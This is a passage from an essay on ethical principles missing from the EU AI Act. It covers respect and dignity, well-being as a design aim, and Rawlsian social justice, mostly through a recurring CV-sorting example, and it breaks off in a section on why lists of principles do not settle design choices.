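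Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are a more serious case. Most had a female voice as the default or only option, and when users harassed early versions, the assistants tended to reply evasively or flirtatiously. Their designers may have wanted a product that offended nobody. Seymour and colleagues think the replies made harassment seem trivial and so disrespected women in general, including women who had never used the device. A survey of satisfied customers would not have revealed this. The researchers suggest that an assistant could challenge an abusive user instead. They also think a development team with many women would have been unlikely to prioritise such replies. This partly supports the AI Act's fairness principle, because Recital 27 mentions including diverse actors.

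The third case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for training image-recognition systems. One photograph of a child carried the label "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". The labels came from WordNet, a database of English words. A dictionary can reasonably record that people use "poor" to mean "pathetic", but that does not make it reasonable to sort photographs of people by such words. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, did the sorting, in a process that isolated them from one another and from the context of the pictures.

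This is probably the paper's clearest example, since distributing the labels evenly between men and women or across ethnic groups would not have fixed them. Seymour and colleagues recommend asking whether the person in the picture would want to be classified this way, and giving people a chance to object to how others process their data. A research team can't ask millions of strangers, but it can guess that they wouldn't want to be labelled "loser".

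### Individual respect and what a classifier cannot know

A hiring program can be fair to women as a group and to black applicants as a group but unfair to black women. Some researchers therefore test combinations of characteristics. If they add enough characteristics, each group shrinks to a single person, but Seymour and colleagues deny that fairness then becomes respect for the individual.

Computer scientists already have a notion of individual fairness, roughly that a program should treat similar people similarly. But "similar" here means similar in the recorded data. A classifier computes its result from recorded facts, so two applicants with the same recorded facts get the same result, whatever else is true of them. Suppose both have the same degree, the same experience and a two-year gap in their CVs, but one spent the gap nursing a dying parent and the other spent it travelling.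 If the program only receives the length of the gap, it can't tell them apart, however much it is retrained.

The paper's alternative, "individual respect", would take account of people's histories and of the traditions, environments and oppressive structures that shaped them. The paper acknowledges that AI systems can't fully provide this, because nothing outside the input data, whose limit it calls the "feature horizon", can affect the result. It adds that a human reviewer helps only if that person has the time and care to look for what the data leaves out. Companies usually buy such systems to save that time.

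This leads to a more radical conclusion than the other examples. If classifiers can't show care respect, then using one for college admissions or criminal justice, and presumably for hiring, is already a failure of respect, however fair the engineers make it. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes the problem more mildly. It treats judging individuals only by numbers derived from group data as a choice between efficiency and recognizing each person's uniqueness and dignity. On that view, hiring software might be acceptable, but someone would have to justify using it.

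The point about input data is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. A recruiter can't weigh a fact they haven't been told either, and a recruiter with two hundred CVs to read will rarely hear about an applicant's dying parent. The main advantage a human has is being able to ask. A program that only reads the fields of a form can't do that, but a system built on a large language model can read a covering letter and ask about the gap. Such a system can take more of an applicant's circumstances into account, though still not all of them.

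Respecting people as individuals can also make decisions inconsistent. Two applicants with the same qualifications could get different results because one told a more moving story, and the other might well call that unfair. Dillon's entry includes a related worry, that respecting people's particular identities brings back the hierarchies that equal respect opposes. Seymour and colleagues do not explain how designers should balance attention to the individual against consistency.

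### Does "human dignity" already cover respect?

An obvious objection is that EU law has named these values all along. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act includes dignity and autonomy, and the 2021 proposal, which was available to Seymour and colleagues, contained similar language. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, condemned manipulative and exploitative practices as contrary to respect for human dignity and warned that social scoring by public authorities may violate the right to dignity. The passage on manipulative and exploitative practices is almost unchanged in Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 28*. The EU's experts also considered interaction. According to the guide *Human Agency and Oversight*, their self-assessment list has 19 questions on human agency and oversight, some of them about a system's effects on affection, trust and dependence.

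The respect paper does not examine the recitals, so it contains no direct answer. The word "dignity" probably covers most of what Kantian respect requires.

It covers the other kinds of respect less well. A lawyer would hardly consider a patronising tutorial or a flirtatious voice assistant a violation of human dignity. Personal autonomy doesn't quite capture care respect either, because care respect starts from people's dependence on each other. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly prefers "respect for persons" to "respect for autonomy", because autonomy fits badly with moral traditions that see people as members of communities. It proposes that communities vet AI systems and consent to them collectively, in addition to individual consent.

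The AI Act's references to dignity also give designers little to work with. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) find that the Act uses the term six times, as both a value and a right, but never defines it. *Normative Challenges* found the same weakness in the proposed Act and argued that criteria for dignity were especially necessary for judging the risks that remain in high-risk systems. Mantelero (2025) criticises the structure of the final Act because its risk-based approach does not centre the law on principles tailored to AI. The objection about coverage is therefore stronger than any claim that the recitals give designers practical guidance.

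### The thermostat and other conflicts

Respect does not always settle what a designer should do either. Seymour and colleagues give a one-sentence example of a smart thermostat in the home of an older person who wants to keep living independently. The person turns the heating down dangerously low, perhaps to save money, and the thermostat blocks the change. Kantian respect counts against blocking it, because the choice belongs to the person. Care respect may count in favour, because the cold could harm them. Ascribed agency also counts against blocking it, since doing so implies that the person can't manage their own home.

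The authors expect such conflicts and argue that they have some value, because designers learn why a decision is difficult and what is at stake when two kinds of respect clash. They also concede that a single philosophical definition of respect for AI would be contentious, and hope for agreement on practical concerns instead. This approach is reasonable for a design meeting, but the engineers must still decide whether a thermostat will obey its user.

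Van Kleek and colleagues supply a rule that the 2022 paper lacks. They write that care for users should ultimately give way to the users' ability to understand and influence their own circumstances. Under this rule, the thermostat should explain the danger, perhaps suggest a cheaper way to heat one room, and then obey the user. This seems right for most people, but it works badly for someone with dementia who no longer understands the warning. Kant's followers disagree about such cases. According to Dillon's entry, some accept intervention when a person's own decisions put their autonomy at risk.

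Care respect may also require looking beyond the device. If the person is cold because they can't pay the heating bill, a thermostat that keeps the heating on adds to their debt. A designer who thinks only about the interface will miss that the energy company or a welfare office could do more for them than any setting.

Respecting one person can also mean disrespecting another. Van Kleek and colleagues describe a shared house in which one family owns a smart device. Other tenants use the same rooms and may reasonably want to tell it to turn the music down. If the landlord owns the device, it could serve its owner's interests by collecting information about everyone who lives there. The same problem arises with the CV-sorting program, which could be considerate to recruiters in ways that disadvantage applicants. A principle of respect needs to specify whom to respect first, and neither paper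 offers a general rule for that.

### Can anyone check whether a system is respectful?

Raposo's worry about vague legal duties applies fully to dignity. In an article on dignity, Rueda and colleagues, including Raposo, point out that writers have used the concept both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. If dignity is an inviolable worth that every human being has, then strictly speaking no machine can damage it, and critics can only mean that someone acted as if a person had none. Rueda and colleagues say that critics often use "dignity" in place of a more concrete complaint about discrimination, lost autonomy or the absence of human contact, and would prefer that they state the concrete complaint.

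Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that dignity is more than its components. They compare it to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but is not the same as income. They also say researchers can measure it and cite a five-item questionnaire on whether people felt others respected their dignity. Anyone who uses the word should specify whether they mean the designer's intention or the user's experience, since the two can differ. For example, a company may copy a feature that customers in one country found respectful, but customers in another may take it as a sign that nobody had thought about them.

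The maker of the CV-sorting program could use such a questionnaire to ask rejected applicants how the process made them feel, and to compare two versions of the rejection letter. The answers would be better evidence than the developers' guesses. But people can feel respected without being respected. Those who have been treated with contempt all their lives may expect very little, as Mills's argument implies, and a flattering program that exploits its users could score extremely well.

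It therefore makes sense to check how the system behaves as well. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) asks developers whether people can leave an interaction with an AI system and turn to a human being if they feel their dignity is threatened. Developers who are unsure must stop and find out. An auditor could check in an afternoon whether people have this option.

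Recent papers contain more such tests, which vary in quality. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026) discusses a checklist with six criteria: free choice, understandable disclosure, minimal data collection, no dark patterns, no discrimination, and "respect for irreducible personhood". An inspector could check for the first five, but the sixth mostly restates the original problem. The paper would have a local assembly with binding power over the system do the checking, rather than outside regulators. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) proposes binding design requirements, including that nobody should have to give up their privacy to get basic services.

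*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns AI that behaves like a person, is more precise about respect. It says a system must not manipulate what users believe, even for their own good, or address them as a case, a risk or a stereotype. The system must also treat a user's description of their own situation as evidence rather than a symptom. Testers could write trial conversations to check each requirement. The last one also shows what respect for an individual could mean in practice, since a hiring system that followed it would have to give some weight to the applicant's explanation of the gap in their CV.

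An AI system can show respect in conversation without acting more human. Seymour and colleagues hope that respect will lead to more sociable machines, whereas *Resisting Humanization* (2026) describes how Chayn, an organisation that supports survivors of abuse, deliberately limits human-like cues in its AI. The paper argues that debates about AI ethics have concentrated on data and bias and paid too little attention to the wording and appearance of what users see. The respect paper identifies the same gap, but limiting human-like cues seems safer for traumatised users.

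Tests like these will never capture everything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls treating a person with dignity a "thick social practice" that requires knowing a great deal of context. Seymour and colleagues would probably agree. They answer the charge of vagueness by saying that respect should give designers questions to keep asking rather than boxes to tick, and they regard its breadth as a strength. Several later frameworks take a similar approach. Moore's *Designing for dignity* (2026) offers a "dignity spectrum" for reflecting on design choices in healthcare AI, and *The Dignity Lens* came out of several years of research in three organisations. Lamberton and colleagues report that a data science team has made the Dignity Lens part of its everyday work. This shows that engineers are willing to use it, but not that their systems treat people better. Ruster, who co-wrote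 the reply, also helped to develop the Dignity Lens.

The answer is fair for designers, who can rewrite a rude message without a court's agreement, but it does not help a regulator who has to decide on a fine. A general duty of respect would make a poor legal rule, though some parts of it, such as giving people a way to reach a human being, could make good ones.

### Well-being as the aim of design

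According to *Recital 6*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, AI should serve people "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". Some design researchers take this aim more literally than the Act does. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should put well-being at the centre of AI systems and keep measuring whether the systems improve it. The paper draws on earlier research and its authors' experience as designers, and reports no new experiment.

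Supporters of this view point out that most online platforms try to maximise engagement, measured in views, likes and shares, because it brings in revenue. They argue that well-being covers much more of what people care about, and that researchers have decades of experience in measuring it. Well-being might therefore be both meaningful enough to be worth pursuing and concrete enough for engineers to work with.

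Sam Harris, whom van der Maden and colleagues cite, goes further. He holds that values such as fairness and transparency matter only as contributions to well-being. If he were right, the AI Act's seven principles would all be means to well-being, and engineers could in theory settle conflicts between them by measuring their effects on it. That would answer the guidance question as well as the coverage question. But van der Maden and colleagues think reducing well-being to a single number is impossible and unwise, and the rest of their paper mostly explains why.

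First, designers have to decide what they mean by well-being. Psychologists distinguish hedonic well-being, which is pleasant feelings and satisfaction with life, from eudaimonic well-being, which includes meaning, personal growth and good relationships. There are also non-Western traditions, such as Ubuntu in southern Africa and ikigai in Japan. A diet app might focus on physical health and a social network on friendship, but there seems to be no agreed procedure for choosing. Design teams therefore still face the pluralist's question of who decides what a good life is.

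Well-being is also difficult to measure. The best evidence about how people feel usually comes from asking them, but few people want to fill in a questionnaire every time they open an app. Platforms therefore rely on behaviour, such as the hours someone spends watching. Research has not established that behaviour can replace people's own reports, and someone may watch for hours because they enjoy it, are bored or can't stop. Another weakness of established questionnaires is that they are designed to give stable results over time and across situations, while social media and AI change quickly.

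Even with a good measure, a company would have to work out what caused a change. Van der Maden and colleagues imagine a teenager who starts eating differently. The bodies they see on Instagram might be the reason, but so might a breakup or a new fitness program. Causation can also run the other way, since people who already feel bad may turn to social media more. The researchers regard identifying the cause as a profound difficulty, because any platform is only a small part of a person's life.

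Measuring a system's effect on well-being may be less hopeless than they suggest. A streaming company could switch off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, for a random half of its users and ask both halves about their sleep some months later. With enough users, other influences on sleep, such as breakups and fitness programs, would even out between the groups. But such an experiment tests only one feature at a time and takes far longer than the usual adjustments to a recommendation algorithm. And if the company didn't tell its customers about the experiment, it would be using them as research subjects without their knowledge, which a Kantian would probably object to.

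Algorithms respond much faster than well-being changes, which is a problem in itself. An algorithm can detect within minutes that someone wants one more episode, but it does not detect that they were tired in an important meeting the next morning. Life satisfaction changes over months or years. Managers may also be tempted to favor quick results, since shareholders expect results every quarter and a well-being project may look like a failure long before it could have worked. One proposal is to use interviews and other qualitative feedback to connect the fast and slow processes. Netflix, for example, could ask people how their viewing habits fit with their sleep and long-term goals.

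Different parts of well-being can also conflict. A social network that encourages its users to meet more people may make them less lonely but also less free to spend an evening as they like. Someone who has just moved to a new city may want constant company, but prefer peace and quiet a year later. Van der Maden and colleagues think such trade-offs have no optimal solution, and recommend taking small steps, regularly consulting the people affected, and being willing to change course. They also consider changes outside the algorithm. For example, a streaming company could change its interface or the figures its board looks at, and a school worried about cheating with ChatGPT could change its lessons.

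Respect and well-being often support the same design. Both are reasons to avoid dark patterns and autoplay that keeps people up at night. They conflict when a person wants something that is bad for them. A designer who cared only about well-being would probably keep the older person's heating on, and might be willing to deceive them about the temperature if that worked better. Dillon's entry describes the wider dispute, in which some of Kant's followers accuse utilitarians, who want to produce the greatest total good, of being willing to use a person as a mere means whenever that increases the total. Some utilitarians reply that their theory can accommodate respect. It seems sensible for a thermostat designer to pursue well-being only by methods that the user could know about and refuse.

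Companies also have reasons not to study closely how their products affect well-being. Research might show that a product makes people unhappy, which is bad publicity, and nobody can promise that happier users will bring in more money. YouTube stopped showing dislike counts and Twitter let people remove themselves from conversations, but van der Maden and colleagues note that outsiders can't tell whether either change helped, because the companies don't share their research on the effects. Facebook and YouTube have used measures of "meaningful" interaction and satisfaction, apparently without consulting the people whose feeds they changed. A law that ordered companies to increase well-being would face all the difficulties of measuring it. A duty to publish what they already know about their products' effects on users would be much easier to write and enforce.

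## The view that the Act's fairness falls short of social justice

Some critics of the AI Act think its idea of fairness falls short of social justice. Fairness in Recital 27 mostly concerns equal access and discrimination, while social justice concerns how a whole society distributes rights, opportunities and wealth. For example, a hiring program could make no more mistakes about women than about men and still give most of the good jobs to people whose parents had good jobs. The most detailed version of this criticism measures the Act against the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice.

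### Rawls's principles and their order

Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. He asked which rules people would choose for their society if they stood behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning that they did not know their own wealth, talents, social position or idea of a good life. Since nobody could bend the rules in their own favour, Rawls thought the result would be fair. He argued that people would choose these principles:

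1. Everyone has an equal right to the same full set of basic liberties.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions:
   - they belong to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and
   - they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society (the difference principle).

The basic liberties include freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties such as voting and holding office, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. They take priority over equality of opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle. A government therefore may not take away poor people's votes in exchange for higher wages, however much the wages would help them. According to *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), this ordering shows how a decision system can be statistically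 fair and still unjust. A hiring program that rejected people for their political views would violate a basic liberty even if it rejected equal shares of men and women.

Fair equality of opportunity also demands more than an absence of discrimination. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) explains that people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects whatever their race, sex or class. If the CV-sorting program gives points for internships, many of them unpaid, applicants who couldn't afford to work for nothing lose out, even if the program applies the same rule to everyone. A Rawlsian designer would look for another way to recognise ability.

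The difference principle is stricter still. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, concludes that when AI becomes part of a major institution, it should make the worst-off people at least as well off as any alternative design would. Building the most profitable system and taxing the profits later isn't enough, partly because Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods a society distributes, and a welfare payment may not restore them.

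### How Westerstrand compared the Act with Rawls

In *'AI Theory of Justice'*, Grace and Bamford applied Rawls's philosophy to the regulation of machine learning in government. Westerstrand (2025) later used it to test the AI Act itself in *Fairness in AI systems development*, focusing on what the Act requires of providers.

Westerstrand, a researcher at the Turku School of Economics in Finland, analysed the final Act of 2024 and four earlier versions: the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Council's amendments, Parliament's amendments of June 2023, and the resolution Parliament adopted in March 2024. She treated the law as a practical argument, in which legislators reason from values, goals and circumstances to what companies must do. She read the texts three times, first tagging passages that belonged to each part of the argument, then tagging those that bore on Rawls's principles, and finally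 looking for overlaps and contradictions between the two sets of tags. This let her compare the Act's promises with its requirements.

The method suits a question about the content of a law, but it involves a lot of judgment. Westerstrand acknowledges that another researcher might have interpreted the Act differently and that her European education probably influenced her reading. Her study also can't show how companies behave, and it predates the AI Omnibus.

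### Basic liberties, and the count of "democracy"

Westerstrand found the Act partly aligned with Rawls's first principle. The Charter has counterparts to all of his basic liberties, and several of the Act's requirements support them. The ban on social scoring protects freedom of thought, although she objects that the ban on manipulation applies only if the harm is significant. The ban on predicting crimes from someone's personality and the strict rules for AI in courts support the rule of law. She mentions COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending, which led to discrimination against minorities. The largest gap in protecting the integrity of the person is the exemption for military AI, because the maker of a targeting system has to look elsewhere for ethical limits.

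The Act's support is weakest for political liberties. Rawls thought all citizens should be equally able to gather political information, judge how decisions affect them, and help set the agenda. AI can produce misleading political material in huge quantities. In response, the Act imposes labelling duties and classes AI used in democratic processes as high-risk. Westerstrand considers this too little, particularly for general-purpose models, which can influence elections. Civil society groups get only non-binding roles, such as advising the authorities and helping to write voluntary codes.

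Westerstrand suspects that lobbying is partly responsible, and quotes Rawls's warning that political liberties lose much of their value when the rich can use their advantages to control public debate. Journalists and campaign groups have documented heavy lobbying by AI companies. But her explanation remains a plausible guess, because she does not trace any change concerning democracy to a particular lobbyist.

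Westerstrand also searched for "democra", to catch "democracy", "democratic" and related words. The string appears 19 times in the final Act and 27 times in Parliament's 2023 amendments. She finds the difference significant, especially because the 2023 document contains only amendments.

The count proves very little. A search does not distinguish a binding duty from a passing mention, and most of a law's mentions of a value may be in its recitals. Documents of this kind also print the Commission's wording beside Parliament's, so the same passage can count twice. A change in Article 9 is much better evidence. Parliament wanted providers to look for risks to democracy as well as to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the final article leaves democracy out, which affects what a provider has to investigate.

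### Who gets the job, and who builds the system

Westerstrand divides equality of opportunity into two questions, one of which is whether AI discriminates when it helps decide who gets a job, a promotion or a place at university. On this question, she credits the Act with banning emotion recognition at work and in education, and with applying its requirements for high-risk systems to recruitment software.

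Westerstrand doubts that these technical measures go far enough. Even if a company deletes applicants' gender from the data, the program may infer it from other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports team. Computer scientists call such details redundant encodings. They exist because men and women have had different lives and opportunities, which a company can't change by cleaning its data. She therefore asks whether some systems should be banned if nobody can adequately reduce their bias.

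In an earlier article, *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, Westerstrand (2024) proposed that employers who want to act ethically should not use AI in recruitment if it risks systematically eroding some people's opportunities, however much efficiency they would gain. Human recruiters are biased too, but Westerstrand argues that this does not justify a lower standard for machines, and that AI tends to make biases systematic. The second argument is stronger than the first. Employers have to choose applicants somehow, so rejecting a program that is clearly less biased than the recruiter may harm the people Rawls wanted to protect. But a widely used program can reject the same person at every employer that uses it, while one prejudiced recruiter affects only one employer's applicants.

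The other question is who gets to build AI. Developers of influential systems have power over many lives, and on Westerstrand's reading of Rawls, access to that power should be open to all. The Act helps small companies somewhat by adjusting the fines they face and giving them free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out systems under an authority's supervision. It also calls for gender balance on its scientific panel of experts, but it does not require companies to reduce the gender gap in their own workforce. Westerstrand thinks minimum requirements will do little to reduce the dominance of a few large firms.

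### No sign that the worst off must benefit most

Westerstrand's most negative finding is that there is no indication the Act steers the greatest benefits of AI towards the least advantaged, as the difference principle requires. The Act protects vulnerable people from some harms, for instance by banning AI that exploits their age, disability or poverty, but she thinks the main beneficiaries are businesses and their owners.

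Her 2024 article illustrates how demanding the principle is with the example of a bank that uses AI to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. The system respects basic liberties, and its developers have dealt with bias appropriately. But it would fail the difference principle if the shareholders benefit most and it doesn't, for example, improve poor people's chances of getting a loan by correcting the prejudices of human loan officers. The bank could still use the system under the AI Act.

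Westerstrand's argument about real-world testing is less convincing. The Act allows companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. Rawls defended his principles with the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and Westerstrand argues that such testing makes the worst outcome far worse. But a company that skips the test may discover a serious fault only after thousands of people have used the product, so maximin might favour a small supervised test, depending on the system. Her later recommendation of stricter limits for tests that could do irreversible harm is more convincing.

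### Does the EU have the power to legislate for social justice?

A defender of the Act could accept all these findings but deny that they are criticisms, because an internal-market law is not expected to redistribute income. The EU can legislate only where the member states have given it the power and national laws would not achieve the same goal, and it can go no further than necessary. Its powers are weaker in social policy, taxation and employment, which probably matter most for the difference principle.

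Westerstrand accepts that it may be unrealistic to expect an EU regulation to require companies to benefit the worst off, and that other policies may be better suited to this kind of justice. But she argues that designers still face the gap between the Act's fairness and social justice. Because the Act's stated goals seem to support social justice, companies may think that complying fulfils their duty.

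The reply works if the question is whether the Act is enough for ethical design. But the finding on the difference principle is much weaker as a criticism of the legislature. The finding on political liberties is a stronger criticism, because Parliament proposed including democracy in Article 9 of the Act, so a lack of power seems an unlikely reason for leaving it out.

### What developers would have to add

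Westerstrand wants companies to consider Rawls's principles at each stage of development, in addition to meeting the Act's requirements:

- Design: work out how the product would affect basic liberties, above all the political liberties that the Act protects weakly. Ask whether it influences who gets positions of influence, and who benefits most from it. Abandon any idea that inherently conflicts with social justice.
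- Development: check whether the chosen model and data could harm particular groups, even if the system isn't high-risk under the Act. If a language model bought from another company has such a fault and the team can't correct it, find a different model. Train developers in ethical reasoning and in building systems that actively improve the position of the worst off.
- Testing: look for unexpected uses, and make basic liberties and equality of opportunity part of the measures of success. Compare the effects on different social groups and revise the product to help the worst off. Avoid trials on real people where a mistake could do irreversible damage, for instance in welfare or health care.
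- Deployment and review: explain the system to users and to the people it affects whenever it could influence their freedom, including where the Act requires no explanation. Keep monitoring it, since the system or its surroundings may change.

Some of this would change decisions. For example, the maker of the CV-sorting program would have to ask at the start who gains from it. The answer might be employers with too many applications, and the team might then add a feature that finds capable applicants without degrees. Voluntary training has also become more important because the AI Omnibus weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI.

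Other recommendations are hard to put into practice. Westerstrand advises companies planning a recruitment tool to evaluate whether it can guarantee everyone an equal opportunity, given that nobody can fully remove systematic bias. Taken literally, this test would rule out every recruitment tool. A more workable test would compare the tool with the employer's current practice. She describes her recommendations as preliminary and says they cover what companies should consider more than how to do it. The study did not include a trial of them on a project.

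### Was Rawls writing about products at all?

Her advice assumes that Rawls's principles apply to companies. Rawls intended them for the "basic structure" of society, meaning its major institutions, such as the constitution, the legal system, property, the economy and the family. An article from the Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, argues from this that fairness in Rawls's sense may be incompatible with algorithms. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) similarly objects that researchers borrow principles made for institutions when they need principles for individual conduct. It adds that Rawls described an ideal society and gave little guidance for an unjust one.

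Westerstrand replies in the 2024 article that scholars disagree about which organisations belong to the basic structure. One account includes only institutions that can legally coerce people, which excludes private companies. Another includes any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. Rawls's own statements partly contradict each other. Westerstrand prefers the second account and applies the principles to every organisation that provides or deploys AI. She does so because these organisations profoundly affect people's lives, can limit people's ability to act as free and equal persons, and help to secure just background conditions for everyone else.

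Gabriel supports her with a more careful argument. He notes that AI already helps to decide who gets parole, welfare, insurance or a mortgage. A lender that labels someone a risk charges them more, which makes them more likely to default. Without some correction, many separate decisions like this can add up over a lifetime and leave people so badly off that they have to accept whatever terms they are offered. Preventing that is one of the roles Rawls gave the basic structure. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) also counts technology as part of that structure, because it shapes markets, laws and even families.

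The argument works for AI in major institutions but probably not for every product. An applicant rejected by the CV-sorting program at one small firm can apply elsewhere, but if most large employers use the program, it comes close to controlling access to a profession. A photo-editing app never has that kind of power. Gabriel calls the case for extending the principles beyond key social and economic practices "somewhat inconclusive", so Westerstrand's claim about all AI organisations seems too broad. Gabriel does think that companies outside the basic structure have a duty not to undermine just institutions.

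*Justice and AI Fairness* (Silva, 2025) makes a different objection, which applies even if AI belongs to the basic structure. Silva argues that Rawls's theory describes a just society and how to move towards one, and was never meant to judge single cases of racism or sexism. Silva also reads "worst off" as the people with the least income or wealth, not women or ethnic minorities. That reading may be too narrow, since Gabriel's list of goods includes self-respect. But the objection is a fair warning to designers who simply substitute a disadvantaged group for the "worst off" in the difference principle.

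Silva mainly objects that Rawls ignores structural power, the advantage some groups have because of a society's habits and institutions. Silva's example is an Iowa schoolteacher who, after the murder of Martin Luther King, told her class that blue-eyed children were better than brown-eyed ones. Silva imagines that she also seats the brown-eyed children in a back corner. Weeks later, a clever brown-eyed girl raises her hand and the teacher doesn't see her, because she has got used to not looking there. Silva compares this to Amazon's recruitment program, which learned from the CVs of people hired in the past, mostly men, and so favoured men. Silva prefers the philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory, which addresses such patterns and the discussions in which disadvantaged people learn to name them.

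### The pro-justice approach

Researchers who study structural power tend to focus on who makes the decisions. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) follow this approach in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* with HEAT, a toolkit that helps providers of high-risk systems comply with the Act and go beyond it. They draw on feminist, anti-racist and disability research, which they argue expresses the spirit of the law. "Bias" is too narrow a word for the harms they have in mind, because a system without errors or bias can still give a company more power over the people it judges. They want developers to ask how a system shifts power.

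HEAT has seven connected areas of work, called spaces, which cover the team and its purpose, risks, the involvement of other people, the user's experience, data, the model, and care after launch. Teams are supposed to return to them throughout a project instead of completing a checklist once.

The most important difference from the Act is that HEAT first requires the team to justify using AI, whereas the Act starts from the assumption that a company will build its system. Developers have to define the problem, consider whether an injustice causes it, describe the best existing solutions (including those without technology), explain what AI would add, and review criticism of similar systems. HEAT gives examples of "exit doors", cases where companies decided not to go ahead, such as one that declined to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The makers of the CV-sorting program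 might find that employers get too many applications because their job advertisements are vague, and that clearer advertisements would help more.

Under HEAT, teams should also involve people outside the company, which the Act only encourages through voluntary codes. This can mean consulting them, giving them influence over the product, or working with them for years on its purpose and scope. Hollanek and colleagues warn against token participation. They recommend paying participants for their time, leaving room for disagreement, and making sure participants can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities. They are also cautious about consent, since someone who needs a service is in a weak position to refuse a company's terms. They suggest writing user agreements together with the people who will have to sign them.

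The Act lets people complain to an authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it does not guarantee compensation. HEAT recommends that providers appoint someone to oversee complaints and let people complain to the company directly and seek redress. This would help a rejected applicant, who may not know which authority is responsible.

Article 16 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the EU's existing accessibility rules. This means that their conclusion that the Act seems to leave accessibility to voluntary codes, which they base on six mentions of disability, mainly as a vulnerability, needs correcting. They are right that this requirement is narrower than their proposal to test products with disabled people and to recognise that bad design can itself disable someone.

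Parts of HEAT also probably do not follow from the spirit of the Act. Article 1 includes innovation and the uptake of AI among the law's aims, so a rule that companies must first consider not using AI goes well beyond the Act. The stronger defence of this rule is ethical, because if a system's main fault is that nobody needed it, testing it for bias later will not correct that. The developers of HEAT worked with product managers and engineers, but their paper reports no results from testing it.

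### Who takes part, who benefits and who is harmed

HEAT borrows from design justice, which *Design Justice* (Costanza-Chock, 2020) describes as design led by marginalised communities and explicitly meant to challenge structural inequality. The movement began with doubts about well-meaning projects. *Generating Shared Principles* (Design Justice Network, 2016) describes a workshop where participants discussed designs the press had praised, including a winter coat for homeless people that turns into a sleeping bag. They drew overlapping circles to show who took part in the design, who benefited and who was harmed.

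This simple exercise shows who shapes a system and who is harmed by it, which a list of values can miss. According to the network's principles, the people whom design decisions harm most usually have the least influence on them. With the CV-sorting program, the software company and recruiters take part, employers benefit, and the harm falls mostly on rejected applicants, who appear only in the last circle. A designer could move some of them into the first circle by inviting jobseekers to help decide what the program should measure.

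AIGA Eye on Design describes how the network and its partners applied the same questions to Sidewalk Labs, a Google sister company that planned a high-tech district in Toronto. The company later withdrew. The article credits a local campaign, though the company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The case shows that the questions can help a project's opponents as well as its designers.

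Participation can conflict with Rawls's principles. The jobseekers who have time for a workshop may not be the worst off, and a group can vote for a design that harms people outside it. A team that applies the difference principle at least has a reason to look for those who didn't come. But a team that relies only on Rawls's principles has to guess what disadvantaged people need instead of asking them.

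### What can one company do about structural injustice?

Both approaches face the objection that a software company can't fix a society's inequalities. The maker of the CV-sorting program did not create unequal schools or poor neighbourhoods. Even if the program helped every disadvantaged applicant it assessed, the effect on society might be small. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to ensure fairness across society. For example, the poorest applicant for a bank loan may be much better off than people who never apply.

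Westerstrand replies that it would be unreasonable to hold AI businesses solely responsible for social justice, which for Rawls results from cooperation between institutions. But some AI providers have more power than some states, so she thinks it fair that they share the work. They can reduce the gender gap in their own teams and build systems that correct injustices rather than just avoid adding to them. She also suggests that they support common rules on social justice instead of lobbying against regulation.

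The last suggestion is probably the most important because of competition. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) observes that companies may not feel bound by Rawls's principles and don't usually try to ensure that the wealth they create benefits the worst off. A firm that spent more on helping disadvantaged applicants could lose employers as customers to a cheaper rival. If every firm had to meet the same requirement, none would lose customers for this reason.

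Her reply leaves open how large each company's share is. Westerstrand says more research and public debate are needed to work out how to divide the labour between companies, governments and other institutions. Until someone does that, developers can be fairly sure that they have a duty not to worsen the position of the worst off, but they have little guidance on how much to improve it.

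## The view that no list of principles settles design choices

Even if the Act's list of values also included respect, well-being and social justice, the makers of the CV-sorting program could accept every value on it and still not know which version of the program to build. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such lists leave the hardest decisions to developers, who have little to help them decide well.

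By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published statements of principles for AI. Many had settled on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The EU's expert group adopted a similar set. Such principles have helped doctors discuss difficult cases for decades, but Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that they owe much of their influence in medicine to the profession around them, and that AI development has no such profession.

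### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of making the patient better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to act in their patients' interests. AI developers have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. The maker of the CV-sorting program owes its main duties to its shareholders, and its customers are employers. If a more accurate program would be harder to explain to applicants, nobody involved in the decision has to put the applicants first. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals face commercial pressure too, but thinks strict regulation keeps it from overriding patients' health.

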